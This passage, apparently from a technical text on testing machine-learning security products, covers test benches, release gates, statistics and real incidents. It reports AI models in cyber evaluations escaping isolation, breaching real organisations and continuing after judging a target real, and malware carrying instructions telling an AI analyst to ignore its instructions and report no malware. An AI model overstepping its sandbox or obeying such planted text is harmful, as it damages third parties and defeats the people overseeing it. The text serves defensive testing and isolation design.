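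Vendors that stay have commercial reasons too. Field Effect (2026), a Canadian company that joined the 2026 round, called the evaluations one of the few opportunities "to separate reality from marketing". In the same announcement, it advertised that it had detected 100% of the attack steps in 2024. MITRE has promised more dialogue with vendors and practitioners for the 2026 round. That could bring some vendors back, but MITRE would have to avoid making the test easier just to attract them.

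### How far to trust the results

A laboratory that depends on vendors for income or for enough participants has a reason not to embarrass them, and one way to avoid doing so is to publish only the successes. AV-Comparatives named the nine products that passed its detection test and gave the others private feedback. A buyer cannot tell from the list how many products entered, or whether a missing product failed or never took part. The feedback may help vendors improve, but it does not help a buyer choosing a product this year.

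Laboratories respond in several ways to the charge that they are not independent. AMTSO's standard requires them to disclose material conflicts of interest, although it does not forbid vendors or anyone else from commissioning a test. SecureIQLab emphasises that nobody commissioned its AI-firewall test. MITRE's legal status prevents it from selling products or competing with industry. SE Labs is giving the evidence from its new programme, PIVOT, to analysts at the research companies Forrester and Gartner, who can examine it and add their own interpretation before publication. Access to the evidence is the most useful of these measures to a sceptical buyer, because it lets outsiders find mistakes whatever their cause. It does not show them attacks that the laboratory chose to leave out.

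Tuning products for a test is a separate problem. MITRE names the group it will imitate months in advance, and the vendors configure their products for that group. IT-Administrator quotes a marketing employee at the security company Exabeam who calls this "MITRE Mode" and says nobody would use the settings in normal operation. In a more extreme case, a vendor builds a version of its product to do well in a test and never distributes it to ordinary customers. AMTSO calls such a version a *golden sample*. Tuning inflates a result for the same reason that choosing a threshold on the test set does.

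Clancy replies that preparation benefits everyone, since vendors upgrade their products before the test and again after they see the results. This is a good argument if the upgrades reach all customers, but upgrades made only to the test configuration don't help them. Field Effect says that it makes no adjustments for the scenario, but a buyer has only its word for that. A laboratory could check by buying an ordinary licence after the test and repeating some of the attacks with the default settings. If the results are much worse, the published score is for a product that few customers have.

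Even the results of an honest test go out of date quickly. SE Labs began its PIVOT attacks in July 2026, planned to finish in October and expects to publish in January 2027. By then, the oldest results will be about six months old. Vendors may have retrained their models several times since July, and attackers will have changed their methods. Commercial products may not decline as fast as the Android detectors in Herzog and colleagues' experiment, but a lead of two or three points in last year's report is weak evidence that a product is still ahead.

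In December 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, proposed reducing this delay through continuous independent assurance, in which adaptive tests and repeatable evidence would replace occasional point-in-time tests (Liles, 2026, *The times, they are a-changing*). Independent testers could also check whether a vendor's fix works and measure how fast a product contains an attack. Talos acknowledges that research is still needed to find out which methods work and what they would cost.

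Liles, who used to work at the testing company NSS Labs, is responsible for getting Cisco's firewalls, email filters and endpoint products tested by laboratories. He was frank about the purpose in his interview with Ciminnisi: "we have to get someone else to say that for us." A large vendor that can update its products quickly may also do better under continuous testing than a small one. The case for fresher results does not depend on who makes it, but buyers should want people with no products in the test to set the rules.

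Continuous testing would also need either far more attacks than a yearly test or the same attacks each time. Suppose a laboratory uses 50 new attacks each month on a product that always stops 90% of such attacks. About 40% of the time, the score would change by six points or more from one month to the next by chance alone. Half of those changes would be increases, which a vendor could present as progress. Repeating the same 50 attacks would remove most of this noise. However, many products send suspicious files to the vendor's cloud service, as Microsoft Defender can, so the vendor may have copies of the test files after the first month. A laboratory could use both kinds of attack and report the results separately. The repeated attacks would test whether an update broke something, and the new ones would measure how well the product handles attacks its vendor has not seen.

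## How an automated test bench is built

Repeating a test after every update requires a *test bench*, which consists of the machines, test data, control software and logs for running tests automatically. Laboratories, vendors and large customers build test benches for different purposes, but the main parts are much the same.

### One test, from sample store to report

Suppose a vendor is testing whether its malware scanner stops a malicious attachment that sends documents from an office computer to an outside server. The *sample store* holds the attachment, filed under its hash, with a record of its *provenance*: where the vendor got it, when it first appeared, and who labelled it and on what evidence. Testers need this record to put samples in time order and to keep near-copies of training files out of the test. If a label turns out to be wrong, they can also find every result that depended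 on it.

The *scenario runner* is the program that controls the test. It reads a plan that lists the sample, the product version and the expected outcome. It then starts a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) on a network isolated from the vendor's. Other machines on this network imitate a mail server, a file share and the outside server. If the imitation is poor, the attack may not work, which baseline validation would reveal.

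The runner installs the product under test, checks its version and settings, delivers the mail and opens the attachment. After a fixed time, the oracle, in this example a short program, checks whether marked documents arrived at the simulated outside server. If that server has crashed, nothing arrives and the oracle wrongly records a success for the product, so the runner should send the server a harmless message before and after each run to confirm it works.

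The *log store* holds the product's score and alerts, the network traffic, and the time of each step. It should be on a separate machine where the test machines can add records but not change or delete them, because some malware deletes logs. Finally, a report program counts the outcomes and links each count to the records it is based on.

### What to reset, pin and keep

A test may leave the virtual machine infected, so the runner discards it and restores a *snapshot*, a copy of the machine saved before the test. This prevents one test from affecting the next. The restored machine's clock may show the time of the snapshot, which would distort any feature that counts events over the past five minutes. The product may also spend its first minutes downloading updates. The runner should therefore correct the clock and wait until the product is running the intended version before starting the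 attack.

To attribute a changed result to a new model, the tester has to *pin* (fix the exact version of) everything else. For a scanner, this includes the feature-extraction code, the threshold, the hand-written rules and the test data. For products that protect AI agents, AMTSO's June draft also lists the language model and its sampling settings, the agent software, and the tools and permissions available to the agent. A label such as "latest" does not pin a version, because the software it refers to changes from one month to the next.

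A tester cannot pin the version of a vendor's cloud service or of a language model that another company hosts. The tester can instead allow connections to that one service and run the old and new product versions on the same day, so that a change in the cloud would usually affect both. Blocking the connection would mean testing a product like Microsoft Defender without its cloud protection.

Some tests require the product to keep state from earlier activity. Certain products learn what is normal on a network, and they lose what they have learned if the runner resets them before every attack. AMTSO's draft gives a related case, in which a tool is harmless when an agent first registers it and becomes malicious later. The product may need a record of the original tool to detect the change. According to the draft, if the tester resets the product in between, the report should state that the test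 did not cover learned behaviour. A practical solution is to run two weeks of harmless traffic through the product and take a second snapshot, so that all tests of learned behaviour can start from the same state.

### Which change needs which test

A *release gate* is a rule that a new version must pass certain tests before it reaches customers. Running every test after every edit would take too long, so vendors need a fast gate and a thorough one. In Zhou's framework for language-model features, developers run tests of the ordinary code at every code change. Larger batches of tests run when the configuration changes or a new model version arrives, and whether the version can move to production depends on the results.

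For a malware scanner, the fast gate might unpack a few malformed files and scan several hundred stored samples, which takes minutes. The full run would happen at every retraining and add recent samples in time order, a search for evasions, the fault-injection campaign and a load test. The full run is also needed when the threshold changes, because a new threshold changes verdicts just as a new model does.

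Zhou suggests matching the tests to the size of the change, so that a new model provider would trigger the whole set and a minor prompt edit only part of it. But Zhou also warns that small changes to prompt templates can alter the output considerably, so it would be safer to run a compact set of important cases after every prompt edit. Zhou proposes such a set, a *frozen regression suite* that includes earlier failures. Zhou compares versions by whether they break a rule rather than by whether their wording is identical. When testers discover a new attack, they add it to the suite.

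### A worked gate

Suppose the vendor of the intrusion detector from the earlier examples has retrained its model. The test set contains 2,000 attacks, 200 from each of ten families, and 100,000 harmless connections. The old version blocked 190 of the 200 attacks in each family and 100 of the harmless connections. All limits and results here are invented.

| Measure | Limit | New version | Outcome |
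| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks blocked overall | At least 1,880 of 2,000 | 1,932 | Pass |
| Attacks blocked in each family | At least 180 of 200 | 150 for password guessing; at least 196 for every other family | Fail |
| Harmless connections blocked | At most 120 of 100,000 | 104 | Pass |
| Delay at rated load | 99% scored within 150 ms; none held over 250 ms | 99.4%; longest 231 ms | Pass |
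| Failure behaviour | Every limit in the fault-injection campaign | All met | Pass |

The limit of 120 false positives allows for random variation. If the true rate is still 0.1%, the number of false positives has a standard deviation of about 10, and an unchanged detector would fail this part of the gate about 2% of the time.

Overall detection rose from 95.0% to 96.6%, but the new version misses 50 of 200 password-guessing attacks instead of 10. The vendor should not release it in this form. Password guessing makes up a tenth of the test, but attackers who learn that it works will use it more often. The obvious fix is to add more of these attacks to the training data and retrain.

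A quicker repair is to keep the old model running beside the new one and block a connection if either model would. This catches everything that either model catches, but it also combines their false positives. If the two models flag entirely different harmless connections, the total is 204. To stay within 120, at least 84 of the harmless connections would have to be flagged by both models. Using the old model only for login traffic would add fewer false positives. Either way, the combination is a new product version and has to go through the whole gate again.

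Smaller losses are harder to judge. Suppose that, in one family, the new version misses eight attacks that the old one blocked and blocks one that the old one missed. If both versions were equally good against this family, each change would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of at least eight losses among nine independent changes would be 10/512, or about 2%. That is fairly strong evidence that the new version is worse if the vendor checks only one family, but a vendor that checks 100 could see about two such results per release by chance. It should test a suspicious family again with new samples before it starts repairs.

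### Staged release and rollback

A version that passes the gate can still fail for a customer whose software is missing from the sample store. For high-risk uses, Zhou proposes a *shadow deployment*, in which the new version processes real inputs but nobody acts on its output. The vendor can then release the version to 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone. Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), similarly advises increasing the autonomy of AI agents only as confidence and assurance measures mature.

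With *automatic rollback*, the product returns to the previous version if a measurement exceeds a limit the vendor set beforehand. Suppose 10,000 machines receive a new scanner and each checks 50 new programs a day. If the false-positive rate rises from 0.01% to 0.03%, the number of wrongly blocked programs rises from 50 to 150 a day, an increase the vendor could notice within hours. Missed attacks produce no such signal, so rollback helps mainly with false positives, crashes and delays. The gate therefore has to catch lost detections before release.

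During a rollback, the product must restore the old model together with its threshold and rules. The fault-injection campaign requires the detector to refuse last year's model file, and the same check could refuse a legitimate rollback. One solution is a signed instruction from the vendor that names the older version to accept. The vendor should also test the rollback on the bench, including on a machine where the new version crashes at start-up.

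### Why nine passes in ten runs is weak evidence

Suppose a module built on a language model blocks an attack in nine of ten runs. The true rate could be well below 90%. The usual exact method finds the lower end of a 95% confidence interval by asking how low the rate p could be while leaving a 2.5% chance of nine or more passes:

10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.555.

For the upper end, the chance of nine or fewer passes must be 2.5%, so 1 − p¹⁰ = 0.025 and p ≈ 0.997. More runs narrow the interval:

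| Passes | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- |
| 9 of 10 | 55.5% to 99.7% |
| 90 of 100 | 82.4% to 95.1% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88.0% to 91.8% |

A gate that requires nine passes in ten runs would let through a module with a true pass rate of 70% about 15% of the time. To support a pass rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, the tester needs 29 passes without a failure.

Some automated systems repeat a failed test and accept the version if a later attempt succeeds. This is reasonable when a network outage caused the failure, but not when the product's output varies between runs. With three attempts allowed, a module that blocks the attack 70% of the time would pass 97% of the time. Attackers can also retry. If a module blocks 90% of attempts, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

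Ten runs of 100 scenarios are also not the same as 1,000 independent tests. One product might block each attack in about 90% of runs, while another blocks the same 90 attacks every time and never blocks the other ten. Both average 90%, but the second has ten gaps that an attacker can rely on. Results for each scenario would show this difference. In its draft, AMTSO asks testers to report the distribution of outcomes and the margin of error. Fixing the model's random seed makes a failure easier to reproduce, but tests with only one seed will miss some of the outputs customers get.

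### Landseer, Dioptra and the risk-based framework

Much of the software published in research on machine-learning defences is not ready for a test bench. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 35 defences to test them in combination. Eleven had no public code, four worked on tables of data rather than images, and six had bugs that the researchers could not fix. The researchers could reuse the remaining 14, some after small repairs, and brought 11 of them into their framework.

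Landseer packages each defence in a *container*, which bundles a program with the exact versions of the other software it needs. A scheduler generates the valid combinations and orders of defences and sends the work to available machines. Many combinations begin with the same steps, so Landseer stores each intermediate result under an identifier derived from the tool, its settings and its input. If the identifier already exists, the scheduler reuses the result. A malware bench could similarly save time by extracting each file's features once and giving them to every new model. However, it should not reuse verdicts that depend on a cloud service, because the service may later return a different verdict for the same input.

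Sharma and colleagues generated about 700 combinations. They compared their results for 15 pairs of defences with earlier studies. Thirteen results agreed with at least one study, and three contradicted at least one. They also found that the order of defences can matter. Removing suspicious training data and adding a watermark (a hidden mark that identifies a model's owner) did not interfere with each other in either order, but when the researchers added a third defence, removing the suspicious data first gave better results. Testing the defences only individually or in pairs would not have revealed this.

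Landseer treats a change of less than 2% as negligible and one of more than 5% as severe. But when the researchers checked whether a defence reproduced its published results, they allowed a deviation of 3%, which they describe as typical variation between runs. A 2.5% change could therefore be noise, although fixed containers remove some of the variation. Repeating runs with different random seeds, which Landseer can do, would test this. All the experiments used one collection of small images and one type of network, so they show that the bench works but don't establish which defences a malware scanner should combine.

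NIST, the US standards institute, offers a more general open-source platform called Dioptra. Users can test how attacks and defences affect a model, and Dioptra records the inputs and results so that others can repeat the experiments. To test a shipped security product rather than a model alone, the user would still have to add the product, the isolated machines and the simulated services.

Zhou's framework is a plan for organising tests rather than software for running them. It divides a language-model feature into its safety filters, the code that builds prompts and retrieves documents, and the surrounding application, and assigns tests to each. The examples come from an assistant on a clinical research platform. Zhou acknowledges that nobody has evaluated the framework across several organisations and that it sets no thresholds. A security vendor can use it to check its test plan for obvious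 omissions, but must set its own thresholds, like those in the worked gate.

### Keeping a test inside the bench

SecureIQLab uses AI agents to attack the products it tests. If the isolation of such a bench fails, the agents can attack systems outside it. This happened in evaluations of how well Anthropic's Claude models could break into simulated systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

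The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that the incidents involved six runs, the earliest from April. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and found all three incidents the next day. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and identified four evaluations, all built by Irregular, in which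 its models had reached the open internet.

The case suggests several requirements for a bench. Before each run, the runner should try to reach an outside address that the tester controls, and start only if the attempt fails. A partner's assurance that the bench is isolated is not enough. Fictional targets need names that cannot belong to anyone, such as addresses ending in ".test", because one model encountered a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An alarm should go off as soon as an unapproved connection leaves the bench, since Anthropic had the transcripts from April but did not find the problem until July.

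Testers also can't rely on the model to stop. According to Hamit, one model concluded that a system was probably real and continued anyway, while another stopped when it reached a similar conclusion. In its November 2026 guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, ASD warns against depending only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The guidance covers tests in which models can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests in which the safeguards have been deliberately reduced. ASD recommends working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its access, giving it only limited permissions and short-lived credentials, and testing the emergency shutdown.

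OpenAI's models escaped deliberate isolation through a previously unknown vulnerability, so a test bench needs more than one barrier. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to deny network access by default and allow only the connections an agent needs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC also recommends separating the machines on which an agent acts from those that run the model, where possible, so that an intruder on one would not automatically control the other.

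Some tests need internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents access to match the tools an attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents went beyond the limits of their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reassessed how it designs evaluations before resuming most of the work around 1 October. A bench for a cloud-connected security product needs similar care, because test activity could reach outside systems through the connection to the vendor.

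US agencies published their own recommendations in October 2026. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, they call for monitoring the model, the test software, the host machine and the network. The article's author, an executive at the security company Mitiga, objects that this list omits the accounts and access tokens through which agents act. A test bench can easily meet this objection by giving each run its own credentials, logging every use of them, and revoking them when the run ends.

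When someone discovers a faulty configuration months later, the tester has to work out which runs used it. This is possible only if the log store recorded the bench configuration, as well as the product version, for every run. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, reports that Irregular traced its customers' public disclosures to one underlying issue in one scenario. It argues that customers should be able to find out whether their own runs used an affected configuration.

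## Incident reports from products in use

Some faults go undetected in testing and first appear on customers' machines. The vendor, a researcher or a court may then publish an account of what happened. These accounts can be used to check whether any of the methods described so far would have found the fault before release.

### The CrowdStrike outage

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the US security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Windows computers running Falcon, its product for detecting intruders, and the computers that received it crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million machines. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals.

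A configuration file, not a machine-learning model, caused the crashes described in CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). According to the review, machine-learning models are built into each release of Falcon's *sensor*, the program on each customer's machine. Hand-written patterns of suspicious behaviour arrive separately from the cloud, in files that the sensor reads while it runs. The update that caused the crashes was one of these pattern files.

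CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a sensor release of February 2024, which added a pattern type for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The pattern type's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch had no effect for almost five months because every pattern had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the 21st field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value.

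One of two new patterns in the July update required a specific value in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's *Content Validator*, the program that checks pattern files before release, compared the file with the definition, found 21 fields in both and approved the file. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. This is an *out-of-bounds read*, in which a program reads memory beyond the end of its data. The sensor treated the data there as the address of some text, but the address was invalid. Part of the sensor runs as a driver in the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer.

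CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Machines that had been offline until then were safe, but withdrawing the file did not restart those that had already crashed. Microsoft published instructions and scripts for repairing them by hand. By the evening of 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online again.

### Why the earlier tests passed

CrowdStrike had tested the new pattern type with 12 automated test cases and, on 5 March, a stress test. It had also released four patterns to customers without trouble. But all the automated cases and all four patterns had the wildcard in the 21st field, so more tests of that kind would also have passed.

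The validator had a faulty oracle. It compared the new file with a definition that did not match the code. It could have detected the mismatch only by comparing the file with what the sensor actually supplied.

Several tests could have caught the fault:

- A test with a specific value in each field would have reached the 21st. CrowdStrike has since made this compulsory for every pattern type.
- Loading the new file on an ordinary Windows machine would probably have crashed it quickly, because the fault occurred at the next relevant notification from Windows. CrowdStrike had instead relied on the validator and on the success of earlier patterns.
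- A fault-injection test that gave the sensor one value too few would have exposed the missing bounds check without anyone knowing about the mismatch.

After the outage, CrowdStrike promised fault injection for pattern files, along with fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs), stress tests, and tests of updating and rolling back. The company already used fault injection and fuzzing on each release of the sensor, but those tests could not cover pattern files written later. A vendor that tests its engine thoroughly still has a gap if new data skips the same tests.

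If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but neither precaution applied to pattern files. It has since begun releasing pattern files in stages and given customers more control over these updates. It also added a bounds check to the sensor on 25 July and hired two outside companies to review the code.

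### What Delta alleges about testing

Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. The airline says the outage forced it to cancel about 7,000 flights and cost it more than $500 million. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* quotes Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike released the update "without minimal testing" or routine quality assurance, and without staged deployment. Delta's complaint also calls the updates "untested and faulty", according to ASIS International.

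CrowdStrike's own reports support part of this, confirming that the company did not release the file in stages and had not run the new patterns in the sensor first. "Untested" goes too far for the pattern type as a whole, which had undergone automated test cases and a stress test. According to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* (2025), Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe referred to Delta's claim that a test on one computer would have revealed the error. The technical account makes that claim plausible.

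On 16 May 2025, Ellerbe allowed part of the case to continue. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that Delta can pursue much of its lawsuit. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* describes the ruling as a defeat for Delta on its most serious allegations, such as fraud and product liability, and predicts that the contract will limit any damages. Both report that the gross negligence claim remains. The ruling does not establish that Delta's account is true, because a Georgia court can dismiss a complaint at this stage only if it is certain that the claim cannot succeed. According to ch-aviation, CrowdStrike argues that its subscription agreement authorised it to update Delta's systems.

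CrowdStrike states in its financial report for the quarter that ended in April 2026 that *discovery*, in which each side must hand over evidence, is still under way. Discovery could reveal internal test records that the public reports only summarise.

Other plaintiffs have been less successful. Shareholders, citing former employees, alleged that CrowdStrike had "no test plans and no quality assurance team" (Reuters, *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage*, 2026). A federal judge dismissed their case in January 2026, mainly because they had not plausibly shown that the company's statements were false or that it intended to defraud anyone. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* records that the shareholders did not appeal. Airline passengers also lost, because a federal airline deregulation law overrode their claims. An appeals court upheld that decision in May 2026, and *Flyer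 Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit* (Curley, 2026) reports that a passenger has asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. In dismissing these cases, the courts did not decide whether CrowdStrike's testing was adequate.

### A similar failure with a learned model

The CrowdStrike case is relevant to machine learning because a model also depends on data files that other code has to read, and a new file can break code that worked with all the earlier ones. This happened on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites.

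Cloudflare's Bot Management uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from an automated program. Cloudflare explains that the model takes a configuration file listing the request features it uses. Willison (2025) quotes the company's account that a change to database permissions caused duplicate entries in this file and doubled its size. The file went to every machine in the network, where the software had a fixed limit on the file's size. Converge Digest gives the limit as 200 features.

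The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling software crashed and returned error pages. According to a summary by the blog stas-in-ops (2025), the older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of 0, though Converge Digest reports that both versions crashed. On Cloudflare's scale, a low score means a likely bot, so a website that blocked low scores would have turned away real visitors. Replacing a missing login count with zero carries the same danger.

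Computer Weekly puts the start of the outage at 11:20 UTC. Cloudflare went back to an earlier version of the file and had restored most traffic by 14:30. Nobody had retrained or attacked the model, and a test of its accuracy would have found nothing wrong. A suitable fault-injection test would have supplied a file with duplicate entries, then one with 201 features, and checked that the software rejected both and kept using the last valid file. As with CrowdStrike, a staged release would have confined the failure to a few machines.

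### The game that fooled Cylance's detector

CylancePROTECT was a malware scanner that Cylance, then owned by BlackBerry, marketed for its machine-learning model. In July 2019, the Australian company Skylight Cyber reported that adding text from a popular game to a malicious file could make the scanner accept the file. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, two Skylight executives had studied how the product extracted features and found that it relied heavily on text inside files and was biased in favour of this game.

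SC Media attributes the bias to Cylance's programmers, who had whitelisted some of the game's program files, perhaps to stop the scanner from flagging them. If so, a fix for false positives created a way to get malware past the scanner.

The method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The larger sample is better evidence, because ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 74%. Cylance disputed the description "universal bypass". The method was not strictly universal, since it failed on about one file in ten, but this hardly matters to a customer.

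A metamorphic test could have found the weakness, because appending text that a program never uses should not change the scanner's verdict from malicious to harmless. A tester could have taken malware that the scanner detected, appended text from many well-known harmless programs to each file, and scanned the files again. If Cylance kept a list of software it had made exceptions for, the programs on that list would have been the best ones to start with.

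Skylight published the report without warning Cylance first, which Loeb (2019) criticises in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* as a departure from responsible disclosure. A vulnerability note co-written by Jonathan Spring for the CERT Coordination Center records that Cylance learned of the problem on 18 July and patched it on 21 July. Cylance stated that it had "fully remediated" the vulnerability and sent the patch to customers automatically. Testing with the same game again would show only that this one bypass no longer worked. To support the claim of full remediation, someone would have to repeat the search with text from other programs.

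### Scores that helped attackers copy a mail filter

In 2019, the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers found a weakness in Proofpoint's Email Protection, a commercial mail filter. The filter wrote its scores into message headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. An outsider who collected enough of these scores could train a copy of the model and use it to work out which kinds of message got favourable scores.

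This is a transfer attack on a product in use, and it was easier because the filter disclosed scores as well as verdicts. The public vulnerability record lists the product as affected up to 8 September 2019 but does not describe a fix. Removing the scores from headers that outsiders can read would make the model harder to copy, though an attacker could still learn something by seeing which messages arrive.

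An accuracy test cannot reveal this weakness, because every score may be correct. A tester has to carry out the transfer attack, which would also show the vendor how much protection it gains by withholding the scores.

### Legitimate mail in the spam folder

Two failures at Microsoft in 2025 involved no attacker. In April, a machine-learning model in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service, began marking messages from Adobe as spam. A few days later it did the same to messages from Gmail accounts. Microsoft told customers that the model had confused legitimate messages with similar ones used in spam attacks, the technology site BleepingComputer reported. Microsoft resolved both problems within about a week. Customers did not have to install anything because Microsoft runs the service.

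An overall false-positive rate can hide this kind of error. Suppose a vendor tests a new mail model on a million legitimate messages. The old version wrongly flags about 1,000 of them, and the new version flags about the same number plus all 500 messages from one large sender. The rate rises only from 0.10% to 0.15%, so the new version would pass a gate with a limit of 0.2%. Separate limits for each large sender would catch the error, just as separate limits for each attack family caught the password-guessing problem in the earlier example. The vendor would need recent mail for this test, because senders change their templates and attackers imitate them.

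Automatic rollback would be a useful second line of defence here, because customers soon notice when expected messages do not arrive.

### Malware that addresses an AI analyst

In June 2025, the security company Check Point described a malicious program containing text written for a language model. The text told the model to ignore its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point tried the program on two OpenAI models, and neither followed the instruction. The program looked like an unfinished prototype, so it is evidence that somebody had the idea but not that the method worked against a product in use.

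In December 2025, the company Koi Security reported a malicious package in npm, a public collection of JavaScript code. The package contained a sentence written to assure any AI reader that the code was legitimate. Here too, the sentence's presence does not show that it led any scanner to classify the code as safe.

Vendors that use language models to analyse files can easily test for this. They can insert various instructions into malware that the product already detects, in places where the text does not affect what the program does, and check whether the verdict changes. Like other tests of language models, this one should cover the whole product and be repeated several times for each file. Two models ignored one crude instruction, but other models might respond differently to a better one.

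### Vulnerability identifiers for learned modules

Security teams track software weaknesses by public identifiers. The best known are CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers, which customers can use to check whether a product has a known weakness and whether the vendor has fixed it. The Proofpoint weakness is CVE-2019-20634.

The CERT Coordination Center published a vulnerability note on the Cylance bypass, and the AI Incident Database has an entry that preserves Skylight's summary. AVID (2023), a database of weaknesses in AI systems, classifies the bypass as an adversarial example and lists it as AVID-2023-V004, a number that dates from four years after the bypass. A customer who searched only one of these databases might not find the other records.

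The usual fields in a vulnerability report do not fit learned modules well. In the CERT note, the severity score is 0 and the fields used to calculate it are blank, even though the bypass let known malware through. The Proofpoint record marks the end of the affected period with a date rather than a version number. Fixes to learned modules are also less durable than corrected code, because retraining can bring the weakness back. A vendor could guard against this by adding the files that demonstrated the weakness, along with the vulnerability identifier, to its regression suite.

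False positives like Microsoft's do not normally receive a CVE number, because no attacker gains anything from them. Customers comparing vendors on such failures have to rely on service notices and press reports.

### Comparing the cases

The third column gives the most direct test, with the benefit of hindsight.

| Case | Failing part | Missed test | Who disclosed it | Public record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
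| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Pattern file and the code that reads it | Load each new file on real machines before release | Vendor, after a visible outage | Two detailed vendor reports; court filings |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Feature file for a learned model, and a fixed size limit | Supply duplicate and oversized files | Vendor, after a visible outage | Vendor report |
| Cylance, 2019 | Learned model and exceptions for a game | Add harmless text to detected malware | Outside researchers | Their report; CERT note; AVID entry |
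| Proofpoint, 2019 | Scores disclosed in mail headers | Train a substitute on the disclosed scores | Outside researchers | CVE entry |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Learned mail model | Measure false positives for each large sender | Vendor's notices to customers | Service notices; press reports |
| Malware with instructions for AI, 2025 | None shown to have failed | Insert instructions into detected malware | Security companies | Their published analyses |

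Neither of the two largest outages was caused by incorrect model output, but this does not mean that data files fail more often than models. A crash on millions of machines is in the news within hours, whereas a model that misses an attack may leave no sign. The table includes only publicized cases, and nobody knows how many similar failures vendors repaired without announcing them, so it cannot be used to estimate how often any of these faults occurs.

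The most detailed accounts come from companies whose disclosures could harm them. CrowdStrike's reports are unusually specific about code and dates, and in them the company admits mistakes that Delta can use against it. But CrowdStrike chose what to include, and the reports do not cover who decided to leave pattern files out of the staged releases or whether anyone objected. The former employees cited by the shareholders described far worse testing than the company did, and no court has yet decided between the two accounts.

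The need for a test of the 21st field is obvious only in hindsight. Before July 2024, it would have been one of thousands of tests that CrowdStrike's engineers could have written, and nothing marked it as urgent. It is fairer to judge the company by whether it loaded every new file on a few real machines, because that check doesn't require guessing what might be wrong. Keeping the last valid file when a new one fails to load doesn't require guessing either, and it would have protected Cloudflare against many malformed files besides the one it received.

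## How test results become evidence of responsibility

After a failure such as the CrowdStrike outage, customers and courts want to know who knew about a weakness, when they knew, and who released the product anyway. A vendor can answer reliably only if somebody wrote these facts down at the time.

### Why a pass mark makes nobody accountable

Accountability requires someone who owes an explanation and someone who can demand it. In *Accountability of AI-based Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems*, Hauer cites a definition by the scholar Mark Bovens, who calls them the actor and the forum, for example a vendor and a court. A pass mark does not show who the actor is or why they made a decision.

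The retrained intrusion detector in the release-gate example blocked 96.6% of all attacks but only 150 of 200 password-guessing attacks. Suppose the vendor had checked only the overall limit and released it, and an intruder then guessed a password at a customer's site. The certificate would correctly state that the detector passed, but that result would not show who was responsible. If a manager had seen the figure of 150 and released the detector anyway, the manager accepted a risk and can be asked to justify it. If nobody had looked at the separate attack families, whoever wrote the test plan is at fault. If the customer had switched off blocking for login traffic, the customer would have to explain why.

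### Who can test what

Several companies may contribute to one module, and each can test only part of it. An *integrator* is the company or department that installs a product and connects it to other systems.

| Party | Tests it can run | What it usually cannot test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data supplier | Check labels against a second analyst's; look for wrong dates and near-copies | How a model will use the data |
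| Model developer | Time-ordered tests; evasion searches with full access; item-by-item comparison with the old version | The rules and fallbacks around the model |
| Product vendor | Tests of the whole product; fault injection; load; updates and rollback | Each customer's software and traffic |
| Integrator | Whether data arrive complete and on time; what happens when a connection fails | How the developer trained the model |
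| Operator | False positives on its own software; whether alerts reach an analyst | The model's parameters; other customers' results |

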